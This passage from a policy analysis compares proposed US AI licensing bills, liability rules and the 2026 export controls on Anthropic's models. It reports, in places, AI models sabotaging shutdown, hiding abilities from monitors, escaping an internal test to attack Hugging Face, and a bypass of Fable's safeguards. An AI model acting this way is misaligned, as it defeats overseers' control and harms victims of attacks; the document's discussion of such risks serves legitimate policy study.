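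The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The dollar threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure for property damage. An incident is also covered, even if it causes no damage, when a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides an ability from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that nobody intended.

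But the Secretary could use this power only after an incident has happened. The announcement from Rep. Lieu's office describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the text of the bill. The bill uses the words "credible risk" in a passage about the controls that companies might have to build, but that passage does not let the Secretary order those controls into use before an incident.

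The sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not cover it. The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began as an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that a test stops being structured once the models escape from it. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reply because it requires a controlled environment.

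A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, so it might reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026.

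### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wrote its own bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and a $500 million revenue test.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

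These amounts match the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model for 45 days, rather than issue an order itself. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would normally stay in use until the department won, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can be offline while the two sides argue.

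Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under present law. The draft would remove other federal agencies' power to suspend models and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be very unlikely to ignore that harm, but the wording would give a developer's lawyers an extra argument against blocking the model.

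The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act's licence partly addresses that problem, because a verifier that approves bad safeguards can lose its business. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

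Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and did not contain everything it wanted. He said a court should be able to act quickly, as in a workplace emergency, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but he accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The last point is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that no other agency could suspend a model, unless Cimino meant powers that agencies use for other reasons.

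Mowshowitz thinks officials should take a dangerous model offline first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. The comparison with workplace safety partly supports this view. As Mowshowitz points out, the government can ask a judge for a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. A court can therefore act quickly if the judge doesn't have to hear from the other side first. Mowshowitz also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

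Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on pre-emption, by which federal law displaces state law. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino offered only further discussion of the procedure for blocking models. On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Amodei agreed that the language on pre-emption was too broad but said the company's position had not changed. The EconoTimes report mentions no revised text.

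### When a catastrophic risk is imminent

Suppose there is a 10% chance that, within the next year, a model already on sale will launch a cyberattack on its own that destroys $5 billion of property. The expected damage is $500 million. Whether the government could stop the model before the attack depends on which of the three texts is law.

Under the FRONTIER Act it probably could. The damage exceeds $1 billion, and the bill's list of catastrophic incidents includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill requires a "material" risk without giving a percentage, but a 10% chance of a loss this large should qualify. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The words "present or impending" describe the risk, and a 10% risk exists today even if the attack would not come for 11 months.

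The developer could reasonably reply that if a risk is imminent as soon as it exists, then every catastrophic risk is imminent and the word adds nothing. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make a word in a statute redundant, so a judge might require the attack itself to be close. The literal reading seems stronger, since the bill has its own definition, but Congress could easily settle the matter by stating whether the risk or the harm must be imminent. The case would also be weaker if most of the $5 billion were lost sales, because the bill counts only damage to property or loss of it.

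The verifier might not alert the Secretary in any case. If the model also brings benefits worth $2 billion a year, these outweigh the expected damage of $500 million, so a verifier could find the safeguards acceptable and would then have no duty to refer the model to the Secretary. The Secretary can issue an order without weighing benefits, but might learn of the danger only from the verifier's routine reports.

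Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could not act yet, even if the chance of an attack were 90%, because no incident has occurred. It could act if the model had, for example, already hidden its hacking ability from a monitoring system, since that would count as an incident even without any damage. Otherwise, the Secretary could act only after an attack, to prevent another.

Anthropic's draft probably would not allow the government to block the model either. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim defines "imminent" in their accounts of the draft. In ordinary speech the word means "about to happen", and a 10% risk spread evenly over a year is less than 1% in any month. If the draft used the FRONTIER Act's definition, the risk might count as imminent, but the judge would still have to consider the downsides of blocking the model.

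A 45-day block would reduce the risk by about 1.2 percentage points and avoid about $62 million in expected damage. If the developer earned $2 billion a year from the model, the block would cost it nearly $250 million in sales. A judge who compared only those two figures would leave the model running. But if the developer could repair the fault during the 45 days, the block would avert the full $500 million and be well worth its cost. So the result could depend more on whether the judge counted the value of a repair than on the meaning of "imminent".

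Besides using emergency powers, a workplace inspector can order an employer to correct a slower danger by a certain date. A licensing authority could likewise add a condition to a licence or decline to renew it. None of the three AI proposals includes a comparable power to stop a model over a serious risk that is not yet imminent. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the Attorney General could ask a court to make a large developer follow its own published framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model with this hacking ability, the court could enforce that promise. A developer that had made no such promise could keep selling the model, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements had obliged it to make one.

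## The case against licensing and for liability through the courts

Opponents of licensing would let companies develop and release AI without permission and make them pay in court for any harm they cause. They say licences protect established companies, shut out developers who publish their models, lock in standards that soon go out of date and give officials power over speech. They also doubt that companies need a licensing law to act responsibly. Lyons (2026) points out in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 without any government order, after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, expects reputation, commercial interest and the fear of lawsuits to encourage such restraint, but a less cautious company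 with the same model could have released it.

### The cost to small companies

Lyons argues that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic can afford a licence much more easily than a start-up can. If the required tests and paperwork cost $50 million, they would take up 1% of a $5 billion development budget but half of a $100 million one. Lyons says this is why economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

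Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, take the drug industry as a warning, citing a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Faster reviews by officials would not reduce that cost much because, according to Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?*, the main expense of this kind of regulation is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides. Guha and colleagues also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. They cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations.

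The best reply is to exempt small companies. If a licence applied only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year, the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for regulation, the $50 million would be less than 5% of any licensed company's annual spending. The drawback is that a small company can also build something dangerous. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a law that licensed only companies with many users would have missed it. A spending threshold would cover such a company sooner than a user threshold.

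Large developers do not always act as if strict rules would help them. California's SB 1047 met significant resistance from industry in 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The state laws passed since then mostly require safety measures that leading developers already use. This is only indirect evidence about licensing, since SB 1047 would not have created a licence. The objection that licensing protects incumbents seems strong against a charter for every AI company, such as Representative Jayapal's, and much weaker against a licence for a handful of firms that already spend billions.

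### Developers who publish their weights

An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's weights for anyone to download and run, may be unable to meet ordinary licence conditions. Smith, for example, suggests that licence holders could monitor what users ask a released model and what it answers, but an open-weight developer can't see what a stranger does on a private computer. It also can't recall the copies if the authority suspends its licence. A licence with such conditions would in effect ban open weights.

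The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that licensing would also fail to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government would need ever wider controls on what people can publish. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that Americans could still download open-weight models released abroad. Steven Koonin argues more generally, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, that no single country can limit what abilities exist because dozens of countries develop AI, although each can regulate how people use AI within its borders.

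Supporters of licensing can reply that open weights deserve stricter treatment because nobody can recall them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair a fault or cut off a criminal. A delay of a few months can also be useful, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. If a foreign developer would publish an equivalent model four months later, a US licence gives defenders at most four more months. That may be enough to repair the most important software, but it does not justify keeping the American model off the market indefinitely.

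### Standards that go out of date

Castro reports that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, while AI developers often measure their work in months. Guha and colleagues report that the median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and that the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, perhaps partly because the FDA relied on less evidence. An AI developer that finished a model every three months would have three newer ones ready before a 10-month review ended.

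Delaying a model's release can also increase some risks. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in a newsletter that Encode reposted, says many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their models. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that outside experts can't examine. This argument applies to release licences but not to licences that also cover training and internal use.

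Guha and colleagues doubt that an authority could write good standards, because a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Frequent updates make the task harder. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI, since it can approve a plan for certain future updates along with the device. The plan does not cover changes such as using the device on a new group of patients, and it is hard to see what the equivalent limit would be for a chatbot.

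A licensing authority would need experts to set criteria, review applications and catch people who never apply. Guha and colleagues expect the number of models that meet any fixed criterion to grow as training becomes cheaper. Researchers at MIT had reported that chatbots could help people with no scientific training start a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and they suggest that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good than licences. Their comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Still, a licensing law should be judged by the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it.

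*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best answer to the problem of dated standards. It recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and write more specific rules as they learn. This would work only if officials closely monitored how companies applied the principles and quickly built their own expertise. Congress could also give the law an expiry date, as S. 2938 does for its testing programme. A Lawfare article warns that laws meant as experiments otherwise tend to remain in force.

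### Lessons from drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell examine why drug approval works and whether frontier AI is similar enough for the same method to apply. They use "approval regulation" to mean compulsory testing combined with an official's power to forbid a product based on the results. The threat of refusal gives companies a reason to test more carefully.

Several features of the drug industry make this possible. A drug is a molecule that officials can identify. They know most of the ways it can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can count how often each occurs in a trial. A company can't easily hide its trials, and insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved drug. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next one.

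AI developers also depend on a stream of new products, which would give them a reason to keep the authority's trust. The other conditions are harder to meet. Customers can modify a model after approval, and even an unreleased model is a risk if someone steals it, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold. The possible harms are also too unfamiliar for anyone to give each a probability. Tests tend to cover only what the testers have imagined. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

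Supervision would be difficult too. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep testing drugs after approval. Within five years, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval regulation is impossible for AI. Large training runs need data centres, which officials may be able to detect, and a few large developers are easier to supervise than many small ones. The concentration that Lyons fears would therefore make a licence easier to enforce. Officials also don't have to choose between approval and liability, since a drug company needs approval and can still be sued.

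### Official power over speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that AI tools are speech because they express their developers' choices and help users express themselves. An official who can block a model can therefore silence many people at once. Castro compares releasing a model to publishing a book and expects safety decisions to become political. For example, a licensing law could have let the government hold up all of Anthropic's new models during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

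The best reply to this argument also comes from the Cato Institute, which in July 2026 called the government's control of releases through informal pressure and export rules worse than formal licensing. A statutory process would at least require officials to give public reasons and allow appeals. Officials without licensing power may still find another way to punish a company they dislike.

Licensing also faces a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an official order or rule that blocks communication before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, distinguish in *Governing AI R&D* between a direct ban on publication and a requirement to get permission. To stop a newspaper from printing a secret, the government must show that publication would surely cause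 "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A permission system can survive a constitutional challenge more easily if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal.

A ban on releasing software counts as a prior restraint if the software is protected expression and the ban applies before publication. The leading cases on whether software is expression come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Putting the software on the internet could count as exporting it.

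Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged these rules because he wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student. In 1996 a district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not have a refusal reviewed in court. The panel did not decide whether the First Amendment also protected object code, the version that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. The panel's decision therefore never became binding precedent.

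Other judges were less protective. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn export a disk of encryption code, although it had let him export the same code printed in a book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea in it.

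These cases give an AI developer a good argument for publishing its training code, which engineers read and discuss. They help much less with weights. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, because both are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. But they expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as those people's own speech. A developer could therefore argue that a ban on its model restricts its users' speech, even if the weights have no protection.

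A licence for training or internal use should be the easiest to defend, because the developer isn't yet publishing anything. A licence for publishing weights is harder to defend. The grounds for refusal also matter. A court might treat a test of whether a model can break into computers as a rule about conduct, and require only that it serve an important public interest. If officials refused a licence because of what the model wrote, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

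Mark and Scher think a ban on instructions for biological weapons could meet even this stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban an organisation from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack. A power to refuse to license models because of political bias would be much harder to defend.

The First Amendment also makes it harder to address outdated standards. Schuett and colleagues want flexible principles at first, but officials who may refuse any model they think unsafe have the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. Congress could reduce this conflict by listing a few dangers in the statute and letting the authority update only the tests for them.

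Castro prefers lawsuits to licensing because they punish speech only after publication, but the fear of a huge award can also keep people silent. The Supreme Court has limited libel awards for this reason since 1964.

### Resilience and who pays for it

Liability does not itself stop an attack, so some opponents of licensing want society to become better at withstanding one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

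Resilience measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report security flaws and helping hospitals test their computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download many of these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer. Resilience also protects against stolen and foreign models, which an American licence can't reach.

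But resilience requires many separate organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. They see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies, but somebody else then has to pay, usually taxpayers or the possible victims. Hugging Face, for instance, had to rebuild its own machines after the July break-in. Liability could move some of that cost back to the company that caused it.

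### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A victim who sues for *negligence* must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case, under which a defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test, the developer in the earlier example would be negligent if it refused to spend $3 billion to remove $10 billion of expected harm. The victim might struggle to prove this, since the developer usually has the records. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, even if its model caused a disaster.

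Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. US courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The rule gives a company reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to consider whether an experiment is worth doing. Judges have not traditionally treated software development as unusually dangerous, so a victim would probably need a new precedent or statute. Strict liability could also discourage useful models, because a developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit.

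*Product liability* makes a seller responsible for a defective product, and both buyers and bystanders can usually sue. Claims about a product's design often require proof that a safer design was practical. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A 2024 European Union directive expressly covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under it.

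The choice of rule would matter to a victim like Hugging Face. It could not use the European directive because it is a company. Product liability would be a poor fit in the United States too, since OpenAI never sold the prototype that led the attack. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face could point to the reduced refusals, the failed containment and the alert in June. Under strict liability, it would need to prove only that OpenAI's dangerous activity had caused its loss.

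Lyons values lawsuits partly because each one produces information about which abilities and design choices hurt people, and industry standards can develop from the results. That is a reasonable way to learn about small, frequent harms, but learning about a catastrophe this way requires one to happen first.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Under all of these rules, a company that can't pay for a disaster still has too little reason to prevent it, which is the problem Shavell identified. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for, the court would charge the developer for that risk as well as for the accident. The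 extra charge would be punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct but Weil would allow without either.

The developer in the example could pay at most $100 billion, so ordinary liability made it face only $1 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the same fault also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident that costs its victim $50 million, and that the $3 billion precaution would prevent both. To make the developer face the other $9 billion, the court must award $45 billion after the small accident ($9 billion divided by 0.2). The developer's total expected liability is then about $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth buying.

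The method still partly works when a developer can't pay the full award. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, *q* the chance of the small accident, *A* the most the developer can pay and *c* the cost of the precaution. If only one of the two events can happen and either would bankrupt the developer, it will buy the precaution when (*p* + *q*)*A* is greater than *c*. With a 20% chance of a small accident, a developer needs only about $14 billion for the threat to work, compared with $300 billion under ordinary liability. If the chance of a small accident is only 1%, it needs $150 billion. A start-up with $1 billion would not have enough reason to spend $3 billion on the precaution, however likely the accident was.

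So Weil's proposal largely answers the objection for rich developers whose mistakes usually cause small accidents first. It does much less for start-ups, for which Weil also favours compulsory insurance. It does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. If officials can't judge an uncertain risk well enough to license a model, as Lyons argues, a jury may not do any better. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that insurers could supply figures. The federal government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

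The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. The $45 billion award in the example is 900 times the victim's loss. An award of nine times the loss would be $450 million and add only $90 million to the developer's expected liability, so the developer would again skip the precaution. The Court allowed an award of 526 times the actual loss in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

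Finally, courts can hold a developer liable only if someone sues. A victim may prefer to settle privately, especially if it does business with the developer, and the court then could not charge the developer for the larger risk.

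## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026, the Trump administration began deciding who could use some of the newest AI models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. It issued a binding order against Anthropic under export law, while OpenAI limited a release after the administration only requested it. Critics on the left and the right call this de facto licensing, meaning control over releases that works like a licence although no law requires one. The White House says no company needed its permission.

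### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

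The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The paper also points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The government could therefore review a model for 30 days and then agree with its developer to keep it from the public for another year.

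The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so neither a developer that received an unfavourable review nor a third party harmed by a reviewed model could use it to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the review could miss important models if their developers declined to take part.

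### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only invited organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter said that "until further notice" the company would need an "individually-validated license" to give foreign nationals access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for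 everyone.

Both sides agree that the dispute began when someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and described the export order as a reluctant last resort. In the letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*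 (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It said that other public models had the same ability, and that a flaw of this kind did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would prevent the release of any new frontier model, because no company can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

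To support its account, Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration that Fable had. The tests are good evidence that the Amazon report did not reveal a danger unique to Fable, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. They do not show whether officials knew of something worse, or whether Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention such a request.

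If many models had the same ability, restricting one developer's models would do little to keep that ability from foreign spies. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Some observers therefore suspected retaliation. But the government could have been sincerely worried about Amazon's findings and still have treated Anthropic more harshly because it disliked the company.

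### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a chip design.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague has, in law, exported it to France.

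BIS usually publishes a list of the exports it controls. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one this broadly.

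Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

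To apply these provisions to Fable's ordinary users, Lutnick had to treat the model as technology and each foreigner's use of it as an export. The second claim is doubtful because a user only types a request and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on the company's computers, and the user never sees them.

BIS had previously taken a narrower view of export controls. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests its members doubted that BIS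 already had that power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to make an existing power explicit.

The possibility of distillation seems a weak reason to treat every conversation with a chatbot as a deemed export. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the department might argue that use can gradually give the technology away. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a program's object code to its source code, and Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed export rule still does not cover object code.

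Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool could qualify, and the company plainly releases it to the user. This might justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The legal case for blocking the model therefore still depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

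The government's strongest case is for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. That restriction would also be the most self-defeating because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

The order's breadth was also a problem, because the military intelligence regulation concerns a limited set of countries and Lutnick restricted access for citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. Four House members from both parties asked for an explanation in a letter dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee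 that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same legal theory against another model.

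### How the restrictions ended

The government began to relent on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

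On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by Hiru News that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" but was the best route to a wider release.

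The request divided the President's allies. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned that restricting access to the best American models would endanger the administration's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 30 June, saying a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The restriction on Fable had lasted 18 days, and the public could use the model again on 1 July.

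By then Anthropic had added a filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests than before. The company said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious flaws, and to provide computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. The government's main way to enforce the promises was the threat of another export order, whereas a licensing authority could have made them licence conditions, with penalties for breach.

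CAISI also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

The main attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, had begun the day before that release. Officials had spent almost two weeks controlling which customers could use the public version, but a greater danger came from an internal test that those controls did not cover.

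### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished designing the voluntary review by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with selected companies and told them the government would not publish it. These companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

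Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

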